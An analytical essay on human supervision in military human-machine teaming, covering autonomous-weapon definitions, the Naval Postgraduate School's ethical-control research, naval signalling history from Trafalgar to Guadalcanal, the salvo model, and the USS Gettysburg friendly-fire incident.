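# Human-machine teaming in military operations: does human supervision improve both effectiveness and ethics?

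## What human-machine teaming is and what is claimed for it

In human-machine teaming, people and machines carry out a military mission together, dividing the tasks and sharing information. The machines are mostly unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, which a person may steer remotely or which may act partly on their own. Armed forces are buying them in large numbers. The United States plans a separate four-star headquarters for them, Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants an initial version working by 1 October 2027, according to a memo that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Most such teams have a supervisor, a responsible person who sets the machine's task and limits and can authorise, correct or stop it. People disagree about whether the supervisor makes the force more effective, more ethical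 or both, or does less than the word "supervisor" suggests.

The supervisor's job varies greatly with the mission. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) simulates a mission in which a sailor falls overboard and an officer on the ship launches a small unmanned aircraft to find him, keep him in view until rescuers reach him, and return. The officer's supervisory role is modest. The officer orders the aircraft to stand off if it gets in the rescuers' way, and can take manual control because it is close by. In the next scenario, the machine follows a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon, where the radio link may fail. The officer therefore has to tell it beforehand what to do if it loses contact or runs low on fuel.

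Now the officer sends an armed craft after pirates who are chasing a merchant ship in small boats. The craft searches for the boats, approaches and tracks them, warns them and, if the warning fails, attacks. The rescue supervisor mostly keeps a machine out of the way, but this supervisor must confirm from a distance, through the craft's own sensors, that the boats are hostile. The supervisor must also control the pace of escalation and decide whether to kill the people aboard, because the craft needs an order before it uses lethal force. The mission may last a long time, and the craft may lose its link to the supervisor.

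### Teams, supervisors and who picks the target

Definitions of a human-machine team vary in breadth. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists four elements: humans, machines with some degree of agency, the interaction between them, and the interface they interact through. By this definition, a pilot and the handful of cheap drone escorts they direct form a team, as do an intelligence analyst and software that tags objects in video. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the academic literature, emphasizes partnership towards a shared objective, which distinguishes teaming from simply operating a machine through a control panel. It uses the term "human-autonomy teaming" when the machines have a high degree of independence.

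Neither definition requires that a person be able to stop the machine, so evidence that teaming works does not by itself show that supervision works. Advocates of both tend to conflate the two.

Supervision can also happen at different times. Brutzman and colleagues accept human authorisation for the critical steps towards lethal force "either in real-time or in advance". The officer can watch and decide as events unfold, or write limits into the machine's orders beforehand, such as areas where it may not fire, periods when it may, and an hour when its authority lapses. Many of these limits come from the rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) underlies these rules and includes the duties to spare civilians and to avoid harm out of proportion to the military gain.

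The two kinds of supervision fail in different situations. Suppose the merchant crew abandons ship in a small boat and ends up among the pirates. An officer watching live video can hold fire, but one who wrote the limits six hours earlier avoids attacking the crew only if they thought of that possibility or happened to write limits cautious enough to cover it.

American policy sorts weapons by a narrower test, which is who selects the target. The standard terms come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

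- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still do a lot by itself, such as finding and tracking candidates, timing the shot and homing in.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

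Academic writers more often refer to a decision loop. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "human in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" is closest to the operator-supervised one. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is a current example of a human-on-the-loop weapon. It destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* places it in the operator-supervised category.

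The pirate mission could fall under any of these headings, depending on the order. If the officer marks one boat on a screen and tells the craft to attack it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the craft chooses among the boats while the officer watches and can abort the attack, it is operator-supervised. If the link drops and the craft goes on choosing, it is in effect autonomous, with no operator supervising it. Under the Department's definition, a particular flotilla qualifies as a "specific target group", but a general class of target does not. An order to attack "armed small boats" therefore leaves the selection to the machine, and the weapon can count as autonomous even when supervision in advance is tight.

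The hardware also doesn't determine which category a weapon falls into. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But in 2023 its chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. If the swarm finds a lone tank nearby, it is unclear whether that tank still counts as a target a person selected.

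### The claim

"Ethical Control leads to better warfighting" is the motto of a research project at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. The project's web page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, lists Don Brutzman, Curt Blais, Bob McGhee and Duane Davis as investigators. The school has built and tested robot submarines since the 1990s, and the group began to worry about run-time ethical limits in the early 2010s, while considering experiments with larger and more powerful vehicles. The missile maker Raytheon funded the 2020 study, and Raytheon engineer Hsin-Fu Wu is a co-author.

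They use "ethical control" to mean that a legally accountable person stays in charge of any force, lethal or lifesaving, and that the machine carries orders both it and the commander can read. Software can check those orders for gaps and contradictions. They present this control as a way to gain effectiveness rather than give it up, writing that humans must remain in charge "and then robots become more effective."

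The argument rests mainly on the fourth scenario. An enemy makes a hospital ship, which the law of armed conflict protects, give off the electronic signature of a warship. A swarm that simply senses, decides and acts attacks the ship. This is a war crime, and it probably leads to an order grounding every unmanned system in the fleet. In the other version, the machines cross-check the contact's identity and need a human's permission before using lethal force. They don't receive it, so the hospital ship survives, and the machines raise the alarm and start looking for the real enemy. Restraint is also militarily useful here, because an enemy can exploit any weapon that fires automatically.

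I would expect most naval officers to find that persuasive, but it is not much of a test.

The decision rules that the researchers wrote for each version determine its outcome. The losing version has no identification step, while the winning one adds both better identification and a human decision, so the comparison can't show which saved the hospital ship. It doesn't include a machine that identifies contacts well but has no supervisor. Brutzman and colleagues list field experiments as work still to do.

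The motto also bundles together claims that could come apart:

- A team of people and machines achieves more than people alone.
- A supervised team achieves more than machines alone.
- Supervision reduces unlawful or mistaken force.

The least disputed claim is that human-machine teams have an advantage over people alone. Nurkin and Siegel expect teams to see more of the battlefield, decide faster, extend the reach of crewed ships and aircraft with less exposure to danger, and cut costs. They drew partly on workshops and interviews with defence specialists, so these are informed expectations more than measurements.

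A soldier's account suggests why people might want a machine's help. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in one location. He authorised fire on that location, but it was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

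His story supports teaming better than it supports supervision, because the step that failed was the approval given by a trained, responsible human. Ramos also limits his case against autonomous weapons to close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, and accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The Naval Postgraduate School's case for the supervisor is set on the open ocean. The hospital ship is a fair reply to him, since an enemy can use deception at sea too, but the advantage of a supervised team over machines alone may well depend on the setting.

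### The rival answers

Critics of the claim do not form one camp, and some of them would reject each other's remedies.

- Supervision costs speed and numbers: in a mass drone attack, The Cipher Brief argues, requiring a person to approve every intercept can cost more lives than letting a supervised weapon fire within set rules. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* confines the speed objection to a specific class of decisions, while Mandle (2026) suggests that the revolutionary potential of drones may depend on full autonomy.
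- Supervision is often nominal: according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), short decision windows and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, turn it into rubber-stamping. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, questions whether a human's mere presence is the central safeguard, and witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough for control, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported.
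- Machines might obey the law better than people, who get tired, frightened and angry. Hill and Gerras (2026) raise a related possibility when they ask whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk could decide more compassionately than a leader whom an AI merely assists.
- No supervision makes some weapons acceptable, on this view, however good their record. The nearest official position is the United Nations' stated aim of a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons by 2026, though a ban of that kind would leave many supervised weapons alone.

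Measurement could settle much of the argument about speed and a good part of the arguments about nominal supervision and machine obedience. But a lower error rate will not change the mind of someone who thinks it is wrong in principle for a machine to select a human target.

### Measuring effectiveness and ethics

Operational effectiveness is how well a force achieves its mission relative to its losses and the time and resources it uses. For the sailor overboard, this means the share of sailors recovered alive and how many minutes recovery takes. For the pirates, it means merchant ships kept safe, weighed against craft lost and money spent. In the memo that Vincent obtained, the leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command project refer to a measure of this kind when they speak of "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than you do.

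Ethics is harder to measure, but one usable measure is the number of "unintended engagements." The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An evaluator could stage the same mission with and without a supervisor, mix civilians and decoys among the targets, and count the unintended engagements in each version.

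A count of unintended engagements would miss unlawful attacks that a commander intended, so lawyers would have to review the intended engagements as well. A force that never fires would have no unintended engagements but would protect nobody, and the Department accordingly rules out never engaging as a way of minimising failure. Error rates can also mislead. In an invented example, one weapon fires 20 times with one mistake, a rate of 5 per cent, and another fires 400 times with eight mistakes, a rate of 2 per cent. The second has a lower error rate but eight times as many mistakes. If removing the supervisor lets a force fire much more often, an evaluator has to report both the rate and the total, along with what the extra firing achieved.

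Planning speed is much easier to record than any of this, which may be why it so often stands in for the rest. But greater speed doesn't necessarily bring better results. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that AI systems had significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in the war in Iran without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. Faster planning can even hide growing risks. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes an "illusion of precision and control", in which operations look optimised while the chance of unrecognised side effects grows. A staff that saves an hour can spend it checking the target again or striking another one, and measuring planning time doesn't show which it did.

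## Communications and naval performance from signal flags to data networks

A supervisor can correct a machine only by learning in time what it is doing and getting an order back to it. Admirals have had the same problem with their captains for more than two centuries, so naval history shows how better communications affect a force. Advocates of modern data networks argue that fleets fight better when they share more information. *Network Optional Warfare* argues instead that naval forces don't need constant centralised communication, and that ships have coordinated by stealth while acting independently "for hundreds of years." It comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, where researchers also argue for ethical control.

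### Trafalgar: flags and a prior agreement

In the mid-eighteenth century a British admiral could signal little beyond what his printed instructions contained, and the meaning of a flag depended on where in the rigging it flew. Lord Howe's signal book of 1790 replaced this system with a numerical one. Ten flags stood for the digits, and a hoist of flags gave the number of an entry in a book that every ship carried. In 1800 the naval officer Home Popham added a numbered vocabulary, which let ships send sentences nobody had foreseen and spell out any word missing from the list.

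Signal flags were most useful at Trafalgar before the battle. On 19 October 1805, British frigates off Cadiz saw the French and Spanish fleet coming out, and a line of ships relayed the news to Nelson, some fifty miles away, within about three hours. Two days later, as his fleet closed in, he sent "England expects that every man will do his duty". He had wanted "confides", but his signal officer suggested "expects" because it was in the signal vocabulary and "confides" would have to be spelled out. The signal contained no instructions on how to fight. Collingwood, who led the second column, reportedly grumbled that he wished Nelson would stop signalling, since they all knew what to do.

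Nelson's captains knew his plan for Trafalgar because he had explained it over dinner three weeks earlier and then in a memorandum. The fleet would attack in columns, cut the enemy line and overwhelm part of it before the rest could turn back. Nelson wrote that a captain who couldn't see or understand the signals could not do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. Gun smoke soon hid most of the flags. The 27 British ships of the line captured or destroyed 18 of the enemy's 33 and lost none.

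Michael Palmer's *Command at Sea* (2005) treats Nelson as a model of decentralised command and argues that better signalling has repeatedly tempted admirals to direct what they should have left to their captains. Trafalgar fits that argument but doesn't isolate the effect of decentralised command. Villeneuve, the French commander, had guessed how Nelson would attack and had given his own captains a standing instruction similar to Nelson's, that any captain not under fire was out of his place. But his crews were less able to carry it out, because they had spent much of the war blockaded in port, had less gunnery practice, and came from two navies. The leading ships of his line sailed on for a long time before turning back to help.

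### Jutland: what the receiver had to guess

By 1916 the Royal Navy also had radio, signalling searchlights and a much longer signal book. About 250 British and German ships met off Jutland on 31 May, in haze and funnel smoke. Andrew Gordon's *The Rules of the Game* (1996) examines one signalling failure in detail. Vice Admiral David Beatty led the fast battlecruisers, and Rear Admiral Hugh Evan-Thomas was about five miles away with four of the navy's most powerful battleships. At 2.32 pm Beatty turned towards the enemy and signalled the turn by flag. Evan-Thomas's flagship couldn't read the flags, and nobody repeated the order by searchlight in time. He held his old course for about eight minutes, and the gap grew to some ten miles. When the battlecruisers opened fire at 3.48, the battleships were out of range and needed roughly another twenty minutes to join in. One battlecruiser, the *Indefatigable*,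 blew up at about the time they did.

Gordon blames naval culture more than the smoke. Evan-Thomas came from a fleet that taught its officers to wait for a signal. His battleships had been with Beatty for over a week, but Beatty had not met with him to explain how he planned to fight.

A worse misunderstanding happened on land. Admiralty codebreakers knew that the German flagship used the radio call sign DK in harbour, and that the German commander, Reinhard Scheer, left the call sign with a shore station whenever he went to sea. An operations officer asked them only where DK was, and they told him it was in harbour. The Admiralty told the British commander, John Jellicoe, that the German flagship was still in port, although it had sailed that morning. That night the Admiralty sent him a largely correct report of Scheer's course home. Jellicoe discounted it, partly because earlier reports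 had been wrong, and the German fleet passed behind him and escaped.

Signals worked well elsewhere in the same battle. At about 6.15 pm one order from Jellicoe put 24 battleships into a line across the German path. Scheer escaped with a single order for every ship to reverse course at once. Captains on both sides had drilled these manoeuvres until the signals needed no interpretation. Communication failed when the receiver had to work out what the sender meant, or when the person with the information didn't know what the commander needed.

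At Jutland, the British lost 14 ships and more than 6,000 men, while the Germans lost 11 ships and about 2,500 men. Dangerous handling of ammunition in the British battlecruisers explains much of the difference. Britain kept control of the North Sea, however, so it is debatable which side lost, and this makes the battle hard to use as evidence that poor signalling loses battles.

### The U-boats: coordination that the enemy could hear

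Radio let Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War from a headquarters on land, direct boats that were hundreds of miles apart. He spread them in a line across a likely convoy route. The first boat to sight a convoy reported it and followed, sending further reports and a homing signal while headquarters called in the others. The pack then attacked on the surface at night. Over a few nights in October 1940, U-boats sank 20 of the 35 ships in convoy SC 7 and 12 of the 49 in convoy HX 79. No single submarine commander could have assembled these attacks, which makes them one of the strongest historical examples of communication improving naval performance.

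The same radio traffic later helped the Allies find the boats. Stations ashore took bearings on the transmissions, and from 1942 many escort ships carried direction finders that could detect even a very short report. An escort followed the bearing and forced the boat to dive, and a submerged boat was too slow to keep up with the convoy. British codebreakers read much of the traffic from mid-1941, lost access for most of 1942 when the Atlantic boats adopted a new cipher machine, and broke the new cipher that December. While they could read the traffic, the Admiralty steered convoys around the lines of waiting boats. The Germans also read an Allied convoy cipher until mid-1943.

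Norman Friedman, in *Network-Centric Warfare* (2009), prefers the term "picture-centric". He emphasizes whether a commander has a current picture of where everyone is, which can come from intercepting the enemy's messages as well as from sending one's own. Germany lost about 40 U-boats in May 1943, and Dönitz pulled back from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Long-range aircraft, escort carriers, better radar and more escorts had all arrived in strength by then, so nobody can say how many of those boats were located through their own transmissions.

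### Guadalcanal: more information than a bridge could absorb

In 1942 the US Navy fought a series of night battles around Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands, using radar and voice radio against Japanese forces that had almost no radar at first. On 9 August, off Savo Island, Japanese cruisers slipped past two destroyers that were keeping a radar watch. An American destroyer broadcast a warning that strange ships were entering the harbour, but the captain in temporary charge of the southern group of cruisers didn't pass word to the northern group, which came under fire a few minutes later. The Allies lost four heavy cruisers and more than 1,000 men.

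On the night of 11 October, off Cape Esperance, the cruiser *Helena* had the enemy on radar and asked to open fire by radioing "Interrogatory Roger". Rear Admiral Norman Scott answered "Roger", meaning only that he had received the message, but in the signal code the word also meant "commence firing", so the *Helena* fired. Scott, unsure who was shooting at whom, soon ordered his ships to stop, though the Americans won the battle.

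A month later, on 13 November, the *Helena* again had the best radar picture, but Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan was aboard the *San Francisco*, which had an older set. He had to ask for ranges and bearings over the same voice circuit that carried his orders. The two forces met at very close range in the dark, and gunfire from the *San Francisco* hit the American cruiser *Atlanta*. Callaghan and Scott died, and the US Navy lost two cruisers and four destroyers. Callaghan's force still turned back a bombardment of the island's airfield, and the Japanese battleship *Hiei* sank the next day.

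Trent Hone's *Learning War* (2018) describes the remedy. In late November 1942, Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his ships to set up what the Navy came to call a combat information centre. Sailors in one compartment plotted radar contacts, lookouts' sightings and radio reports together, and an officer there told the captain what mattered. Nimitz left the layout to the ships, which tried different arrangements before the fleet settled on standard ones. The centre changed how information already aboard reached the captain, without adding any transmitters or sensors.

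The order did not improve results immediately. Days later, at Tassafaronga, Japanese destroyers on a supply run sank one cruiser and badly damaged three others in an American force that had radar. In August 1943, at Vella Gulf, six American destroyers sank three of four Japanese destroyers without loss. By then the American ships had information centres, but they also had torpedoes that worked better, crews who had trained together, and a plan that let two divisions attack separately with few orders.

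These battles are a poor sample because they are famous and because historians look for signalling failures after a defeat. The confusion over "Roger" at Cape Esperance was as bad as the confusion over Beatty's flags, but it receives far less attention because the side that made the mistake won. Gunnery, weather, numbers and luck also differed every time, so the record can't establish that either more or less communication wins battles. It supports the narrower claim that messages helped when sender and receiver already shared a doctrine (an agreed way of fighting) and when sending them didn't reveal more to the enemy than to the fleet.

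### What coordination is worth: the salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, used a short equation to compare warship designs in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). He wanted something "with which to make exploratory computations", as quoted by the Center for Maritime Strategy, rather than a forecast of any particular battle.

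Ships with guns wear each other down over time. Missiles arrive in a pulse, as CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains: the defenders shoot down or decoy some of the salvo, and whatever remains counts against the number of hits the ships can take. For an attack by side A on side B, the losses are:

ΔB = (αA − zB) ÷ x

- ΔB is the number of B's ships that the salvo puts out of action. It can't fall below zero or exceed the number B has.
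- A is the number of attacking ships, and α (alpha) is the number of well-aimed missiles each one fires.
- B is the number of defending ships, and z is the number of incoming missiles each one stops.
- x is the number of hits needed to put one defending ship out of action, which may be fewer than it takes to sink it.

Suppose three attackers each fire eight missiles at a group of six ships. Each ship can stop one missile per salvo and is out of action after three hits. If all 24 missiles arrive together, the ships stop six and the other 18 hit, putting all six ships out of action. If the attackers' salvos arrive separately, the ships stop six missiles from each and two get through, for a total of six hits, or two ships out of action. Arriving together therefore triples the hits from the same number of missiles. This example assumes the ships can stop six missiles from every salvo, although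 in practice their defence would weaken a little as they took damage.

That is a strong argument for communicating, but the call that coordinates the attack may also reveal it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991), which cites studies of World War II carrier battles in the model's support, describes a version with two more terms, each running from 0 to 1. Scouting effectiveness, σ (sigma), scales down the attack if the attacker has located its targets poorly. Defensive preparedness, τ (tau), scales down the defence if the defender isn't ready:

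ΔB = (σαA − τzB) ÷ x

A radio message can raise the attacker's σ by sharing target positions. If the enemy overhears it, the message also raises the defender's τ. In the example, suppose the six missiles stopped per salvo represent a defence that is only partly alert. A coordinated attack that alerts the defenders still scores more hits than three silent, separate ones until the alerted defence can stop 18 missiles. Losing attackers is more serious. If the enemy traces the radio call and sinks one of the three ships before it fires, 16 missiles arrive and ten hit. If it sinks two, eight arrive and two hit, which is fewer than the three separate attacks would score.

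The value of a transmission depends on how likely the enemy is to hear it and what the enemy can do in the time left. The model takes both as inputs. It shows what coordination would be worth, but not whether a given radio or data link would provide it.

Hughes's own conclusions from it were about the number of ships. His earlier report, *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, found that having more ships is the most consistently useful advantage. If one side has twice as many, each ship on the other side needs twice the striking power, defensive firepower and staying power to break even. This favours fleets of many small ships, but such fleets have more captains to coordinate, and their ships are less able to survive an attack once found.

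### Three silent hydrofoils

In February 1993, three small US Navy missile boats tried something very close to the worked example. Jeff Kline, a retired captain who once commanded one of them, the USS *Aquila*, tells the story on the Naval Postgraduate School's *NOW Blog*. The boats were hydrofoils, which can lift their hulls out of the water to travel at high speed. They played the enemy in a fleet exercise off North Carolina, with orders on the last day to disrupt an amphibious landing.

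The *Aquila* had survived four days by practising emission control, which means limiting radio and radar transmissions so that an enemy can't find or jam a force. She crept close to shore at night and mixed with fishing boats in the early morning. Before the last attack, her captain used a visual signal to give the other two boats a time at which all 24 missiles should arrive, since the boats couldn't communicate once apart. He then sent the two boats to the north and east so that a single searcher couldn't find all three.

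At 6.30 am the *Aquila* began picking up the radar of an approaching amphibious ship. Her crew plotted the changes in its bearing, estimated its range without turning on their own radar, and had a rough firing solution by 7.10. The captain waited until 7.50 to release the missiles, then turned on his fire-control radar to mark the attack for the umpires and left at high speed. An aircraft "sank" the *Aquila* within half an hour.

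The umpires credited the attackers with eight of the planned 24 missiles. The other two boats either had been found and destroyed while approaching at high speed or had failed to get a firing solution. Against the defence in the worked example, eight missiles would score two hits, compared with 18 for the full 24.

Kline counts the day as support for radio silence, with some reason. The boats were outnumbered, but one of them launched its attack, and the target gave itself away with its own radar. The captain had accepted beforehand that the missiles might not all arrive together, because he cared more about getting one boat through. But silence also had a drawback. The *Aquila* held a firing solution for forty minutes because nobody could tell her that the others weren't coming or give them her bearings. The exercise wasn't repeated with the boats using radio, so it can't show whether talking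 would have led to 24 missiles being fired or three boats being sunk early.

### Network-centric and network-optional warfare

In a 1998 article in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued for network-centric warfare, the idea that a force gains more from linking its sensors, commanders and weapons than from improving each ship or aircraft alone. The best example is defending an aircraft carrier against missiles. A cruise missile skimming the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until its last minute or so, but an aircraft overhead can detect it much sooner. If the aircraft sends the ship radar data good enough to guide a weapon, the ship can fire earlier and perhaps twice. In the salvo model, that raises the number of missiles each defender stops.

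A carrier also gives up little by transmitting, because it needs radar and radio to run flight operations anyway. In an essay reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School, Hughes called network-centric warfare appropriate for carrier groups and other large formations that have to transmit almost continuously. He thought it poorly suited to large numbers of small, cheap ships fighting close to shore, where they can hide among islands, fishing boats and merchant traffic.

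For those ships, Hughes and Don Brutzman, one of the researchers behind the ethical-control project, proposed Network Optional Warfare, in which ships send few, deliberate, hard-to-detect messages instead of constantly exchanging data. Brutzman says Hughes came up with the name when he interrupted Brutzman's briefing on optical signalling to tell him that this was what he was really describing. A commander chooses how much each ship transmits on each mission. Ships might listen to broadcasts from headquarters without answering, reply in short bursts, or signal to each other by laser, flashing light or flags. A shared signal book lets them send a precise order in a short message, much as Howe's did.

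The concept works best in a surprise attack by small or unmanned vessels in crowded coastal waters. An enemy who can't detect their transmissions has to guess where they are, and they can choose when to switch on their radars. The US Navy also adopted some of this thinking for larger ships. In 2016 Admiral Mark Ferguson, who commanded US naval forces in Europe, said his ships almost constantly operated under some degree of emission control. He told captains to stop asking what to turn off and to ask "why you are turning something on". Ships there also trained without satellites and GPS, which was prudent given that jammers now routinely cut off drones over Ukraine.

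The evidence for the concept is weaker than the argument for it. The school lists stealth, surprise and survivability as opportunities, but its students have mostly measured the messages themselves. Steven Debich, for example, found in laboratory tests that a compact encoding compressed structured data up to 19 times more than the Navy's existing network equipment did alone. Shorter messages take less time to transmit, but these tests do not show whether that helps win battles.

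After playing a simple communications wargame in 2015, a class at the school recommended mixing communication methods and changing the mix during a mission, rather than choosing between radio and no radio. In the game, a large drone lost its satellite link. The players sent missile boats, but the enemy tracked them by their radios. A smaller drone then lost its data link. Finally, patrol boats came within sight of the enemy with all their radios jammed and had to withdraw before they could report, leaving headquarters with no picture of the situation.

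Comparisons of fighter pilots with and without data links support networking with firmer measurements, and Ukraine's remotely controlled sea drones have tested long-distance links in combat. Neither settles what small, silent ships should do. In Network Optional Warfare, when a machine stays silent to avoid detection, its supervisor can't watch it continuously, so most of the supervision has to go into the orders it receives before it leaves.

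### The *Gettysburg* and the friendly jets

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two of its own carrier group's F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The cruiser was running air defence for the group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, the kind of force that network-centric warfare suits best. That night the group had carried out its first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen, then spent hours fending off drones and cruise missiles. The two jets were coming in to land when the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the cruiser fired at the second jet about forty seconds after the first launch, and that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths away.

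The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. In the official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly on seeing a mistake) on the cruiser.

Three systems should have enabled the cruiser's crew to identify the jets. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded radio query that only a friendly aircraft can answer correctly. Link 16 is a data link that aircraft and ships use to report their own positions and identities. The Cooperative Engagement Capability merges radar tracks from several ships and aircraft. Shukla writes that all three had known problems on the *Gettysburg* when it deployed.

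Yet the correct identification existed in several places:

- The first jet had checked in with the carrier's approach control, so the people bringing it in to land knew what it was.
- The strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on the supposed missile at 11.25 pm GMT, around the time of the first launch, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).
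- The *Gettysburg*'s own operators had "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly, in the words of the investigation that The Washington Times (2025) quotes.
- The aircrews knew, of course. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us."

Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

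It didn't reach the captain partly for technical reasons. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before, and in the last five hours the crew reset the system five times without reporting it up the chain of command. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and that the group's radar aircraft also had radar trouble.

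The faults were more dangerous because a new watch had just taken over and didn't know that IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators quoted by Air Force Times described the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing IFF reply is good evidence of an enemy only if the equipment works. The system labelled the jets "unknown", and observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the crew relied too heavily on what the ship's technology showed them.

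A better grasp of the plan could have made up for much of this. Someone who knew that jets were due back on that path at that hour would have had reason to doubt the label. Nelson's captains could fight without signals because they already knew his plan, but the crew of the *Gettysburg* had neither a dependable signal nor the plan. The cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its operators didn't understand the timing or the return route, according to the passages quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had operated with the strike group on seven of the previous 45 days, and the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of a refuelling ship.

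Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three similar cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His account is unofficial, relies on unnamed sources and predates the release of the Navy's report. According to Eyer, one operator on the *Gettysburg* did get a correct IFF reply from the jet. The ship then lost the track while the helicopter landed, and the crew labelled it a hostile missile when it reappeared. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to stand out from the noise. If Eyer is right, the cruiser's crew had correctly identified the jet twice, and might have saved it if one sailor had shouted across the compartment.

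The investigators held the captain chiefly responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, whose IFF problem also affected other ships. The software repairs were necessary, but the investigators found that people across the group had enough information, so it is doubtful that a better network alone would have been enough.

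The admiral commanding the strike group and his staff could have stopped the second shot. They supervised the cruiser through "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts on his own judgement unless a superior countermands him. An operator on the loop has the same power to override a weapon. The investigators found that the admiral should have intervened before the second launch, and that the officer running his battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Once the staff's screens showed a friendly track and the first missile was in the air, they had about forty seconds to intervene.

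## Writing orders that people and machines can both follow

A supervisor who has forty seconds to intervene, or no radio link, depends on the orders the machine already has. The Naval Postgraduate School group behind the ethical-control project has worked on such orders since the 1990s. In a March 2020 briefing, Brutzman and colleagues summarized their research question as "can qualified robots correctly follow human orders?" They want a commander to be confident that a distant machine will do what its orders require and nothing they forbid.

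They consider an order good if an officer can read it and either approve it or say that a human crew could carry it out. They assume an order needs rewriting if the officer can't follow it. They also treat ethics as a set of limits on an ordinary mission plan, so the machine doesn't need a separate faculty for moral reasoning.

### From a plan to checked orders

A planner first cuts the mission into phases, each with one goal, such as searching an area. A phase can end in three ways:

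- Success: the machine achieved the goal.
- Failure: it couldn't achieve the goal.
- Exception: it has broken a limit or is about to.

For each ending, the orders name the next phase, so the machine never has to invent one.

The group's earlier version had only two outcomes, success and failure. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) counted a breach of an ethical limit as a failed task, though they suggested separating the two. The difference matters in one of their examples, in which a robot submarine is following an enemy submarine that slips into a protected marine reserve. If the robot had lost its target, it might sensibly search elsewhere, but at the edge of the reserve it should turn back or ask a commander. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman,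 Blais and colleagues (2017) use the third outcome more broadly, including when a phase runs out of time or the machine can't tell whether it succeeded.

Every limit has to be a yes-or-no question, such as "Am I outside the hazardous area?" The legal test of proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military gain, can't be written this way because the considerations behind it are, according to the 2013 paper, "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable". The orders can therefore only require the machine to get permission from a person who will apply the test.

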